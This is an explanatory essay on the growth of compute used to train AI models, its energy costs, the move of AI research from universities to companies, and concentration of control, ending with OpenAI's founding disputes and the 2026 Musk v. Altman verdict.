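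1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ operations

That is about 0.0056 petaflop/s-days. Amodei and Hernandez give 0.0054, presumably because they worked from less rounded inputs.

The other way starts from the hardware. AlexNet trained for about five and a half days on two graphics cards, each capable of 0.00158 petaflop/s. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so Amodei and Hernandez assumed that the cards ran at a third of their capacity:

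2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 × ⅓ ≈ 0.0058 petaflop/s-days

The two methods don't always agree this well, and Amodei and Hernandez aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three. That was accurate enough because the growth they found was far larger.

### From AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 Go program that learned without human games, used about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. Amodei and Hernandez calculated that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months.

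A 300,000-fold increase is about 18 doublings, which take about 62 months at 3.4 months each. That matches the five years between the two systems. If compute had doubled every six months instead, it would have grown only about 1,300-fold over the same 62 months, so a fairly small change in the doubling time changes the result more than 200-fold.

Before 2012, training compute had doubled only about every two years, roughly as fast as chips improved. The later growth came mainly from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and from their employers' willingness to pay for them. Most results from 2012 to 2014 took one to eight graphics chips, while large ones from 2014 to 2016 took 10 to 100. The source of the growth matters for concentration because better chips give everyone more compute for the same money, while running 100 chips costs about 100 times as much as running one.

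### A separate class of very large models

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) applied the same methods to 123 notable systems and found that training compute doubled about every six months between 2010 and 2022. Their data were consistent with the earlier result, showing a doubling time of 3.7 months from AlexNet to the end of 2017.

The difference comes from slower growth after AlphaGo Zero. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest training run would have grown about 500-fold between AlphaGo Zero and OpenAI's GPT-3, released in May 2020. According to a count by Alex Lyzhov, cited by Sevilla and colleagues, it actually grew 1.5-fold.

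Their preferred explanation is that there were two trends. From late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, large companies trained some models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as the existing trend would have predicted. Compute for these very large models then doubled about every ten months, while compute for other models kept doubling about every six. Amodei and Hernandez had drawn a single line from AlexNet, which belonged to the ordinary trend, to AlphaGo Zero, which belonged to the large-scale one, so the jump in spending looked like faster steady growth.

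This fits the later data better than a single trend does, but the boundary between the classes is somewhat arbitrary. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the very large models by eye, then chose a statistical threshold to match. They found fewer than 20 such models and say they are not confident in the distinction.

### Would cost stop the growth?

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated how soon the OpenAI trend would become unaffordable. The compute used in the largest runs was growing about tenfold a year, while the price of compute fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest run would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million. He assumed that a company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, about a year's research budget at Amazon or Google, and that the US government could spend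 $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP.

A 2,000-fold increase, from $10 million to $20 billion, would take 3.7 to 4.6 years. The government would reach its limit after five or six years. Much cheaper specialised chips might add three or four years, so Carey concluded that the trend would have to end within 3.5 to 10 years.

The rapid growth in training compute ended almost at once, long before spending came near Carey's ceilings. By one estimate, GPT-3 cost $4.6 million to train, less than Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero. Sevilla and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the slowdown, including a chip shortage, the difficulty of splitting one model across thousands of chips, and budgets much smaller than those ceilings.

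Growth continued at a slower rate. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks trends in AI, lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run. It used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 5.8 million petaflop/s-days, which is about 3,000 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the factor would have been more than 100 million. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (Bartoldson, Kailkhura and Blalock, 2022) cites an extrapolation of the faster trend in which the largest model of 2026 would cost more than the annual output of the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost about $490 million, based on 246 million chip-hours at roughly $2 each.

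Carey also asked when a training run would use as much compute as simulating a human brain for 18 years. The median estimate of that amount was about 7 million petaflop/s-days, which he thought the trend could reach within 3.5 years. Grok 4's training run came close after seven years. But the estimates he used ranged from 200 to 70 trillion petaflop/s-days, so the comparison is very weak evidence of how near AI is to human ability.

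### From growth to exclusion

People who worry about concentration usually argue that the best results need more and more compute, and that few organisations can afford it. If both claims are true, only those few can produce the best results.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case for the first step in his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that general methods that use more computation have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He called the lesson bitter because building in knowledge usually helps at first and is more satisfying to the researcher.

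Sutton picked his examples in hindsight, but they are important ones. His argument doesn't by itself imply that poorer groups will be shut out, since he had in mind the steady fall in the price of computing. If cheaper computing were the only source of growth, a poorer group could get the same results by waiting a few years. Poorer groups are shut out when the leaders also spend more each year, as they have. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, training compute for notable models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because of higher spending.

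Amodei and Hernandez themselves listed important results that took little compute. Some of these appear below with a few of the larger runs.

| Result | Year | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder (a way to generate new data) | 2013 | under 0.0000055 |
| Early version of DeepMind's Atari program | 2013 | 0.000027 |
| Adam (a widely used training procedure) | 2014 | under 0.0007 |
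| AlexNet | 2012 | 0.0054–0.0058 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 0.089 |
| Google's translation system | 2016 | about 79 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | about 1,860 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | about 5.8 million |

The Transformer, the design behind modern language models, took about 1/20,000 as much compute to train as AlphaGo Zero did in the same year. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, estimated that training its larger version on rented chips would cost $289 to $981. The first step of the argument is therefore too strong if it covers new ideas, but it holds up much better for record-setting systems, including those that later showed how much the Transformer could do.

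Even when a model's final training run is cheap, the experiments leading up to it can be expensive. Strubell and colleagues went through the logs of one of their own language-processing models and found 4,789 training runs over about six months. Renting chips would have cost $52 to $175 for one run and $103,000 to $350,000 for all of them. Owning the chips also makes training much cheaper. Carey calculated that AlphaGo Zero's final run would have cost about $35 million at Google's public rental prices, and guessed that Google's own cost was about a tenth of that.

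Efficiency gains also weaken the argument, because they make old results cheaper. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) reports that a 2021 design matched the quality of the original Transformer and was 4.2 times faster. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Universities and small companies can now use capabilities that no one could buy a few years ago.

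However, the leading companies benefit from the same efficiency gains and use them to advance further. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes this as the Jevons paradox, in which total spending on a resource rises as it becomes cheaper to use. Finding the gains also takes compute. In 2024 most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

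Grok 4 shows why companies pay for such experiments. Its developers trained it on more data than any earlier model, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect that it lacked improvements other companies had found through experiments. Compute alone doesn't guarantee the best model, but a group without it can't do the largest training runs or many of the experiments that would make them cheaper.

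Strubell and colleagues thought this would stop academics with good ideas from testing them, and proposed a shared computing centre paid for by government.

### The energy critique

The same paper is better known for its estimates of carbon emissions. Strubell and colleagues measured each machine's power draw, multiplied it by the training time, and added 58% for cooling and other overheads. To convert this energy to emissions, they assumed the US average of 0.954 pounds of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour.

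Training the larger Transformer once came to 192 pounds. Their largest estimate was for a Google project that had used an automated search to improve the Transformer's design:

1.58 × 274,120 hours × 1.515 kilowatts ≈ 656,000 kilowatt-hours

At the average emissions rate for US electricity, powering the search produces about 626,000 pounds (284 metric tons) of carbon dioxide, as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes, including fuel. The search raised a translation score by only 0.1 points.

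This estimate was 88 times too high. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, recalculated the emissions from records of the actual search and got 3.2 tons, less than three passengers' return flights between San Francisco and New York. The estimate assumed that the search trained full-size models, but it mostly trained small trial ones. That mistake alone would have made the estimate 18.7 times too high for an average organisation. The rest of the error came from Google's more efficient chips and data centre.

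Most of the researchers who corrected the figure worked for Google, which had an interest in a lower one. They also had data that Strubell and colleagues could not get, and their explanation of the error is convincing. They accepted the broader argument that papers should report energy use and that reviewers should give credit for efficiency.

Roy Schwartz and colleagues had made a similar proposal in *Green AI*, first posted in 2019. They used the term "Red AI" for research that improves accuracy by using more compute, and wanted papers to report the number of operations as a measure of efficiency. Operation counts are easy to compare across machines, but a lower count does not always mean a faster network. Bartoldson and colleagues changed an image network so that it needed far fewer operations, but it ran more slowly because it spent more time moving data.

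Carbon estimates for recent models are much larger than the one that Patterson and colleagues corrected. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, mostly from gas turbines, and emitted about 150,000 tons of carbon dioxide, more than 500 times the uncorrected 2019 figure. The inputs are uncertain because xAI's public statements about the training were vague, but even if the estimate is too high by the same factor as the 2019 one, emissions were well over 1,000 tons.

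The 2022 forecast was that total emissions from training would level off and then fall, so the emissions from a single run such as Grok 4's don't disprove it. But it relied on efficiency improving faster than demand grew, and demand has grown very fast. In mid-2026, AI chips worldwide drew tens of gigawatts for training and use combined, which Epoch AI compares to peak demand in New York State.

### Chips, data centres and spending in 2026

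Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026). The cost of training them has grown about 3.5-fold a year, more slowly than compute because chips have improved. Since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. The best chips have nevertheless become more expensive. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the release prices of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubled about every five years, while their speed in the kinds of arithmetic most used in AI doubled in under two years.

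The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has as much computing capacity as 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. A typical one-gigawatt site, about the size of the largest today, costs $38 billion to build, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as the year before. Both companies rent most of their chips, so the ownership of chips is even more concentrated than their use.

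In April 2026 Axios reported that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion in AI that year. In June Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. The $700 billion is more than the cost of building leading models, because it includes capacity for running models and for renting to other companies. OpenAI split its compute in 2025 about evenly between research and serving its users.

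Updating Carey's calculation gives later dates. If training costs keep rising 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4's $490 million, the largest run will reach his $20 billion limit for a company in about 2028 and his $200 billion limit for a government in 2030.

The supply of chips may slow growth sooner. The computing power of new AI chips is growing only 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as compute for leading language models. Developers have made up part of the difference by taking a larger share of the world's chips and training for longer. According to Epoch AI, much of the world's AI compute is still not used by the top laboratories, so their share can rise further, though not indefinitely. Longer training accounts for about a third of the growth since 2018, but Epoch AI expects runs to reach about nine months by 2027, beyond which longer training would probably not be worthwhile. Even if growth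 slows, the largest runs will keep getting more expensive at the current rate of chip improvement unless their compute grows by less than about 50% a year.

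## The move of AI research from universities to companies

The compute divide is the gap in access to compute between large companies and most universities. It mattered little in 2012, when a university group could win the ImageNet contest with two gaming cards. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable models and identified the quarter that used the most compute for their time. University laboratories made about 65% of these large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. In 2022, teams of only company researchers made 81% of them.

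Good research doesn't always need a large model, so these figures alone don't show that universities are doing worse work. The more serious worry is that the divide keeps people out of AI research or changes what they study.

### AI conferences and the rest of computer science

For *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) collected 171,394 papers published at 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Conferences matter more than journals in computer science. Ten of the conferences covered AI, and the other 47 covered subjects such as software engineering and mobile computing. Ahmed and Wahed treated the ImageNet result of 2012 as an outside shock because few researchers had expected it and it changed AI much more than other subjects.

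Comparing AI conferences before and after 2012 would mix the effect of deep learning with any general change in how much companies publish. The synthetic control method avoids this by using the unaffected conferences to estimate what would have happened without deep learning. For example, if the number of company papers at an AI conference always equalled the average at two other conferences before 2012, and those two later have 22 and 42, the estimate for the AI conference is 32. If it actually has 76, the estimated effect is 44 papers. Ahmed and Wahed used a more general version, which finds the trends that the 47 conferences share, measures how closely each AI conference followed them before 2012, and allows for the size of each conference.

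The table gives their estimates of the yearly change in papers at each AI conference, averaged over 2012 to 2019. University ranks come from the QS world ranking.

| Group | Each paper counted in full | Each paper divided among its authors |
|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology companies | +44.5 | +22.1 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 | +18.3 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | no clear change | −6.1 |
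| Universities ranked 101–200 | no clear change | −6.2 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 | −11.9 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 | −7.1 |

When papers count in full, a paper by researchers at Google and Stanford adds to both of the top rows. This double counting was common, as about 21 of the technology companies' 44 extra papers had a co-author from a top-50 university. Dividing each paper among its authors removes the double counting, and every group of universities outside the top 50 then loses ground. Losing ground here means publishing fewer papers than estimated for a conference of that size. Because AI conferences grew quickly, a university could lose ground even while publishing more AI papers than before.

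The averages also don't show how steep the rise was. The technology companies gained little until about 2014, but by 2019 they had roughly 180 more papers per conference than the estimate.

To check their method, Ahmed and Wahed applied it to software engineering conferences, and to AI conferences as if the shock had come in 2009. Neither test showed a clear effect, which is good evidence that the change was specific to AI and began after 2012. The size of the companies' gain is less certain. If companies moved researchers into AI from other subjects, the comparison conferences would have lost company papers, making the gain look too large. Ahmed and Wahed accept that this may have inflated their estimates for later years.

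### Was compute the cause?

The comparison shows the overall effect of deep learning's rise, of which compute was only one part. The ImageNet result also made large private data sets and people who knew how to train networks more valuable. Companies had the data and could afford to hire the people. Deep learning also made AI more profitable, which would have attracted companies even if chips had been free.

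Ahmed and Wahed also found that company papers at AI conferences increased along with OpenAI's estimates of the compute used in leading models. However, there is only one estimate a year for the whole field, and it doesn't show how much compute any particular group had. Anything else that rose quickly after 2012, such as AI researchers' salaries, might have fitted just as well.

They also compared the words in abstracts at one AI conference from 2012 to 2018. A term scored higher the more often a group used it and lower if it appeared in most papers. "Graphics processing unit" and "convolutional neural network" scored higher for technology companies than for universities ranked 301 to 500. Terms for older methods and "computational cost" scored higher for these universities. Either a shortage of chips or a shortage of deep learning specialists would produce this pattern.

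Large companies outside the technology industry had plenty of money, yet their presence at AI conferences didn't clearly change, so money alone was not enough. They probably lacked both large data centres and AI specialists, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of compute from that of specialists. Compute very likely contributed to the change, but this study doesn't show by how much. A better test would need figures for each group's actual compute, or a case in which some universities received chips and similar ones did not.

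### Professors and students who left

In 2004 about 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities took jobs in industry. By 2020 almost 70% did. Between 2004 and 2018, 221 AI professors at North American universities also accepted industry jobs, according to a summary by the economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin in *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020).

Gofman and Jin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, found that students at universities that lost professors went on to start fewer AI companies and raised less money for them. In their earlier summary, a one-standard-deviation rise in departures of tenured professors, four to six years before a class graduated, reduced the number of future AI founders in that class by 13%. According to Simon Business School's *The AI brain drain*, the effect was largest for PhD students, and strongest when the professors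 had left before the students enrolled. This fits the explanation that students missed out on those professors' teaching. The study measured start-ups, not research, and did not weigh the loss against what the professors achieved in their new jobs.

In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues used the affiliations on published papers to track 60,701 AI researchers with at least five years of records. About 8% moved from a university or public body to a company. Their results imply that researchers who published on deep learning were about 77% more likely to move in a given year. The figure fell to about 19% after they allowed for citations, number of papers and co-authors. Companies therefore seem to have recruited widely cited people, many of whom worked on deep learning.

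AI researchers who moved from universities to companies initially rose about eight percentage points in the citation rankings compared with similar researchers who stayed. They then lost 0.7 points a year, so the advantage would disappear after about a decade. Jurowetzki and colleagues see this decline as a possible long-term loss to public knowledge, but the research also had more influence for a fairly long period than it would have had at a university.

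Staff departures are a rival explanation for the decline of universities, but they may partly result from the compute divide, since some researchers leave to get access to chips and data. Ahmed and Wahed later covered compute, data and staff together in a *Science* article with Neil Thompson of MIT. Thompson said people might worry that academics would get priced out, and that "our research is saying that's in fact happening", MIT Sloan reported. Companies' share of the ten largest models had risen from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Public funding was far too small to compete. US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, while industry worldwide spent more than $340 billion.

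### Do companies study fewer topics?

If companies work on a smaller range of problems than universities, a shift of research towards companies could leave some useful ideas unexplored. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) tested this on AI papers from a large public archive of preprints. A program sorted the words in abstracts into topics, and the researchers measured how evenly the papers were spread across those topics.

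One of their measures of diversity squares each topic's share of the papers and adds up the results. With four equal topics, the total is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If one topic has 70% of the papers and the other three have 10% each, the total is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52, which indicates less diversity. Other measures also account for how different the topics are from each other.

On most measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and then levelled off from about 2017, although the number of papers kept growing fast. This is a weaker finding than a fall in diversity would be. The data end in August 2020, before most of the growth in research on large language models, so they can't show whether diversity has fallen since.

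The evidence that companies do narrower research is mixed. In equal-sized samples of papers, research that involved companies was less diverse on every measure. It focused more on subjects such as recommendation systems, online advertising and running networks on graphics chips, and less on health or the social effects of AI. Klinger and colleagues then compared 188 organisations, adjusting for the number of papers each had published. Companies' research was still narrower in most of the 18 estimates, but only five were statistically significant at the 5% level. The organisations with the narrowest research included universities such as MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, as well as Google and Microsoft.

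Moving researchers from Google to Stanford might therefore do little to make research more diverse. Koch and Peterson's explanation, that benchmarks pushed everyone towards the same methods, would apply to both places. The top universities also work closely with companies, which could make their research more alike.

According to the OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?*, an essay on these results, concentrating on deep learning may be efficient if it saves effort on dead ends. The success of deep learning since 2012 makes this plausible. But neural networks succeeded partly because a few researchers kept working on them while they were unpopular. Some diversity is worth the lost efficiency even when one method is clearly ahead, though nobody has measured how much.

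### Working with four chips

Universities still publish most of the research on foundation models, large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected about 6,500 papers on these models from 2022 to 2024, most of them accepted at eight leading conferences. The senior author was at a university for 4,851 of the papers and at a company for 1,425.

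This is compatible with companies making nearly all the large models, because most of the papers studied models that already existed. Only 13% focused on a model's initial training, while 36% covered adapting a trained model and 49% covered using one. The researchers most often worked with the Llama models from Meta, Facebook's parent company, whose parameters anyone can download. The typical accepted paper used four graphics chips.

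Papers from institutions with more computing power tended to get more citations, but many things could explain this, including the institutions' reputations. The hardware figures are also unreliable. Only about 17% of papers gave the number of chips. When Hao and colleagues surveyed authors, 46% of those who had given a number said they had used more, sometimes for experiments they left out of the paper.

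Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, studied citations in more detail, using 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. They measured each paper's computing power by multiplying the number of chips in its largest set-up by the chips' top speed. From 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most computing power had 84% to 90% of the reported total in a given year, but only 27% to 32% of the citations. After allowing for subject, year and other factors, papers with ten times as much computing power ranked only 3.5 percentage points higher in citations. Adding computing power to the statistical model explained less than half a percent more of the variation in rank.

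These results are good news for a researcher with a modest budget and a good idea, but they are weak evidence that the compute divide is harmless, because they cover only papers that a leading conference accepted. Someone who abandoned a project for lack of chips, or never started it, doesn't appear in the data. Only 38.5% of the papers gave enough detail to calculate their computing power, and the measure leaves out how long the chips ran, so a team that used eight chips for an afternoon is counted the same as one that used them for three months. Many kinds of work that don't require training a large model, such as new tests and data sets, also earn citations.

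Universities remain far behind companies in building leading AI models. Allen and Taufer, two American computer scientists, report in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (November 2026) that industry made nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and that Epoch AI identified none from universities. Industry's share has since passed 90%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Allen and Taufer also cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics chips at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for renting computers online.

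Allen and Taufer are just as concerned about differences between universities. In the latest year of a survey of American computing departments, research spending near the top of the range rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while spending near the bottom hardly changed. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of this research, approved 19% of applications in its 2025 financial year, down from 26%. Poorer universities also have fewer staff to help write applications, so their researchers spend more time competing for grants. They acknowledge that there is little systematic data on smaller universities, so how much research the country loses this way is unclear.

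### Free models and cheaper training

Companies give away much of what university researchers need. Google and Facebook developed the two most popular free software packages for building neural networks, and Google published the Transformer design. Google's language model BERT cost more to train than many university projects could afford, but anyone could download it. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of papers at one leading conference that studied or used BERT or closely related models rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021. Companies also benefit, because outside researchers find faults and suggest improvements.

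Free models from companies are the best counterargument to the claim that the divide shuts universities out, but they leave universities dependent on what companies choose to release. A researcher with a finished model can adapt it, test it and measure its parts, but can't find out how different training data would have changed it without training another one. Stanford HAI reports that the most capable models are also the least transparent, and that developers increasingly withhold the training code and the size of the data set. Free models are therefore least useful for studying how the most capable systems came to behave as they do.

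Researchers can also train models with less computing power than the original developers used. Pythia-1B's developers trained the language model, which has about a billion parameters, on 64 graphics chips for three days, or 192 chip-days. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) found that four chips could do the same job in 18 days, or 72 chip-days. Many university groups could manage that, and a model of this size is large enough for studying many questions about training. Some work needs far less computing power; the network that the Alignment Research Center tried and failed to explain fully had 432 parameters.

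Savings like this don't make it practical to train the leading models on a few chips. Four A100s, the chips that researchers in these studies used most, would perform at most about 1.9 × 10²¹ operations in 18 days. Training Grok 4 took about 260,000 times as many, which would take the same four chips more than 12,000 years.

### Public computing for researchers

Governments could buy compute for universities to share. The main American effort is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which supported about 900 research teams and educators in the first two and a half years of its pilot. In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million for a centre to run it. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads the project, and Allen and Taufer report that the new centre is still working out how a permanent resource will operate. A separate NSF programme that gives researchers time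 on shared academic computers is funded only until 2027.

The $35 million award is about a fourteenth of the estimated cost of training Grok 4, though it pays for setting up a centre and so doesn't measure all the compute that researchers will get. Demand can also exceed supply for much smaller projects. By 2023 academic demand for graphics chips on Canada's national computing platform had grown 25-fold in ten years, and the platform had recently been able to meet only about 20% of it.

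A shared resource may also fail to reach the universities that have fallen furthest behind. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about 71% of users of the national shared computers and took roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Some of this imbalance is unavoidable, since those universities employ many of the people who do such research. Reserving time for smaller institutions would help only if they also had staff who could use it. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that running large clusters requires specialist engineers, whom few university groups employ.

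One recommendation is to direct public compute towards work that companies are likely to neglect, such as interpretability, safety, and models for tropical diseases or less common languages. This is more realistic than matching the companies' largest training runs, because examining a model usually costs far less than training it. To examine a model that its owner keeps private, researchers would also need the owner's permission or a law that requires access.

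## Control of AI by a few owners

The owners of the most capable AI models decide who can use them, at what price, and which outsiders may examine them. Critics call this concentration, a word that covers separate worries about market share, the research agenda, the power to investigate the technology, and political power. Even if customers could choose among six rival companies, independent researchers could not study any of the models if every company refused them access.

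### Four arguments about concentration

The argument about market share is that few companies sell the best models, the cost of training keeps new companies out, and companies that face no new rivals can charge more or offer less. Evidence for it would include rising prices, failed attempts to enter the market, and the same companies staying ahead for years.

American regulators measure market concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results, much as Klinger and colleagues did for research topics. A market with a total above 1,800 counts as highly concentrated. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic, estimated that in 2025 Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. The squares of those three shares alone total 2,770. But Menlo also estimated that OpenAI had 50% in 2023 and Anthropic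 only 12%, so the leader's position has not been secure. The price of a given level of performance has also fallen steeply. The first premise is therefore well supported, but so far the third is not.

Control of AI by a few companies could leave useful research questions unstudied. The argument is that researchers tend to study what their employers and funders will pay for, and that the few companies supplying much of the money, models and chips have little interest in some questions that matter to the public. Better evidence for this would be that researchers changed topics after taking the money. Showing that company-funded researchers choose different topics isn't enough, because companies may fund people who already share their interests.

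Outsiders can answer some questions about a model only with access to its parameters, training data or records. The owner controls that access and has a reason to refuse it if the answer might be embarrassing. For example, only Google had the records that showed the 2019 estimate of carbon emissions was 88 times too high. Google gained from publishing that correction, and would have had less reason to publish one that made it look worse. Refused requests, blocked papers and cases in which outsiders with full access contradict the company would be evidence of this problem.

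The argument about political power has three premises: very capable AI would give its controllers unusual influence over economies, governments or armies, only a few people would control it, and nobody could stop them from misusing it. The first premise is mostly about systems that don't exist yet. In an extreme version, whoever owns the first such system gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. Present evidence is mainly relevant to the last premise, because anyone can check who has the legal power to overrule the head of a laboratory and whether they have ever succeeded in doing so.

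### Google, DeepMind and the founding of OpenAI

In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind for a reported £400 million. The company, which Demis Hassabis and two partners had founded in London in 2010, aimed to build AI with general, human-level abilities. Google already employed many leading deep learning researchers, including the three who had won the 2012 ImageNet contest.

In May 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to the entrepreneur Elon Musk that he thought humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The message is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection drawn from a later lawsuit and OpenAI's own posts. A month later, Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When it wasn't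 obvious what that meant, five people, including Altman and Musk, would decide.

Altman's argument depends on the new owner being better than Google, and his plan would still have left the hardest decisions to a very small group. Musk feared DeepMind in particular, and wrote in February 2016 that it was causing him "extreme mental stress" and had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". These emails are good evidence of what the founders feared but poor evidence of what DeepMind intended, because the writers were competing with it for the same researchers.

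OpenAI (2015) announced itself in December as a non-profit research company that would not need to earn a financial return. It wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" and promised to encourage its researchers to publish. The copy of the announcement in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), posted the same day, instead ends that phrase with "as is possible safely". The founders were worried about both concentration and safety, and the word "safely" allowed for the possibility that the two concerns would conflict.

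OpenAI's donors had committed $1 billion, though its founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. Elon Musk had suggested the figure, writing that $100 million would sound hopeless compared to what Google and Facebook were spending. He contributed $38 million himself in the first years.

### The 2017 dispute over control

By 2017 OpenAI's founders had decided that donations would not be enough. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, explained why in an email that June. A large cluster of chips had once been useful mainly for running many experiments at once, so a university laboratory could still compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to use hundreds of chips on one experiment, and the smallest competitive cluster had become 10 to 100 times larger. In July he guessed that OpenAI could build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that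 outperforms people at most valuable work, with less than $10 billion of hardware.

OpenAI (2024) published these emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* to defend itself against Musk's lawsuit, so it had a reason to choose those that helped its case. By its account, OpenAI and Musk agreed in the summer of 2017 to create a for-profit company, and Musk then demanded a majority of the shares, initial control and the post of chief executive.

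In an email of September 2017, Musk set out the board he wanted. He would appoint four directors, and the common shareholders would elect three, initially Sutskever, Altman and their colleague Greg Brockman. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but expected the board to grow to about 16, at which point his influence would be 25%. However, a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so Musk's appointees could have blocked the growth that was supposed to dilute his control.

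A week later Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that this structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had warned them that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and they did not want a company in which Musk could do the same. They also admitted that they had ignored the issue for weeks because they were thinking about their own shares. Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to keeping it non-profit. In January 2018 he wrote that everyone except Google would become irrelevant without "immediate and dramatic action", and proposed expanding AI work at his car company, Tesla, as one way to compete. He left OpenAI's board the next month.

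The founders had agreed that no single owner should control AGI, but they had not agreed on how to raise billions of dollars without giving someone control in return.

### The charter, the profit cap and Microsoft

In its charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". To avoid a race, it also promised to stop competing with and start helping any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first, typically when that project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. OpenAI also said it would publish less over time because of safety and security concerns, and it cited such concerns in 2019 when it held back the full GPT-2 model.

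In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm, which the non-profit's board controlled. It capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first investors, and anything beyond the cap would go to the non-profit. The cap would make little difference to a moderately successful company, but it would matter a great deal if AGI produced the wealth that the founders expected. According to a 2022 message that OpenAI later released, the board could also cancel all the shares if safety required it.

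Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, partly as computing, and its investment later passed $13 billion. OpenAI had avoided control by Google and by Musk but now depended on another of the world's largest technology companies.

### What the court decided in Musk v. Altman

Musk sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and Brockman had broken a promise to keep OpenAI a non-profit and had enriched themselves. He wanted both men removed and up to $134 billion in damages paid to OpenAI's charitable arm. OpenAI's lawyers replied that nobody had promised to keep it a non-profit forever, and that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company as long as he controlled it.

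During the three-week trial in Oakland, California, Altman testified that OpenAI's founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person". Brockman revealed that his shares were worth about $30 billion. On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors found after two hours that Musk had sued too late. According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), the jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims.

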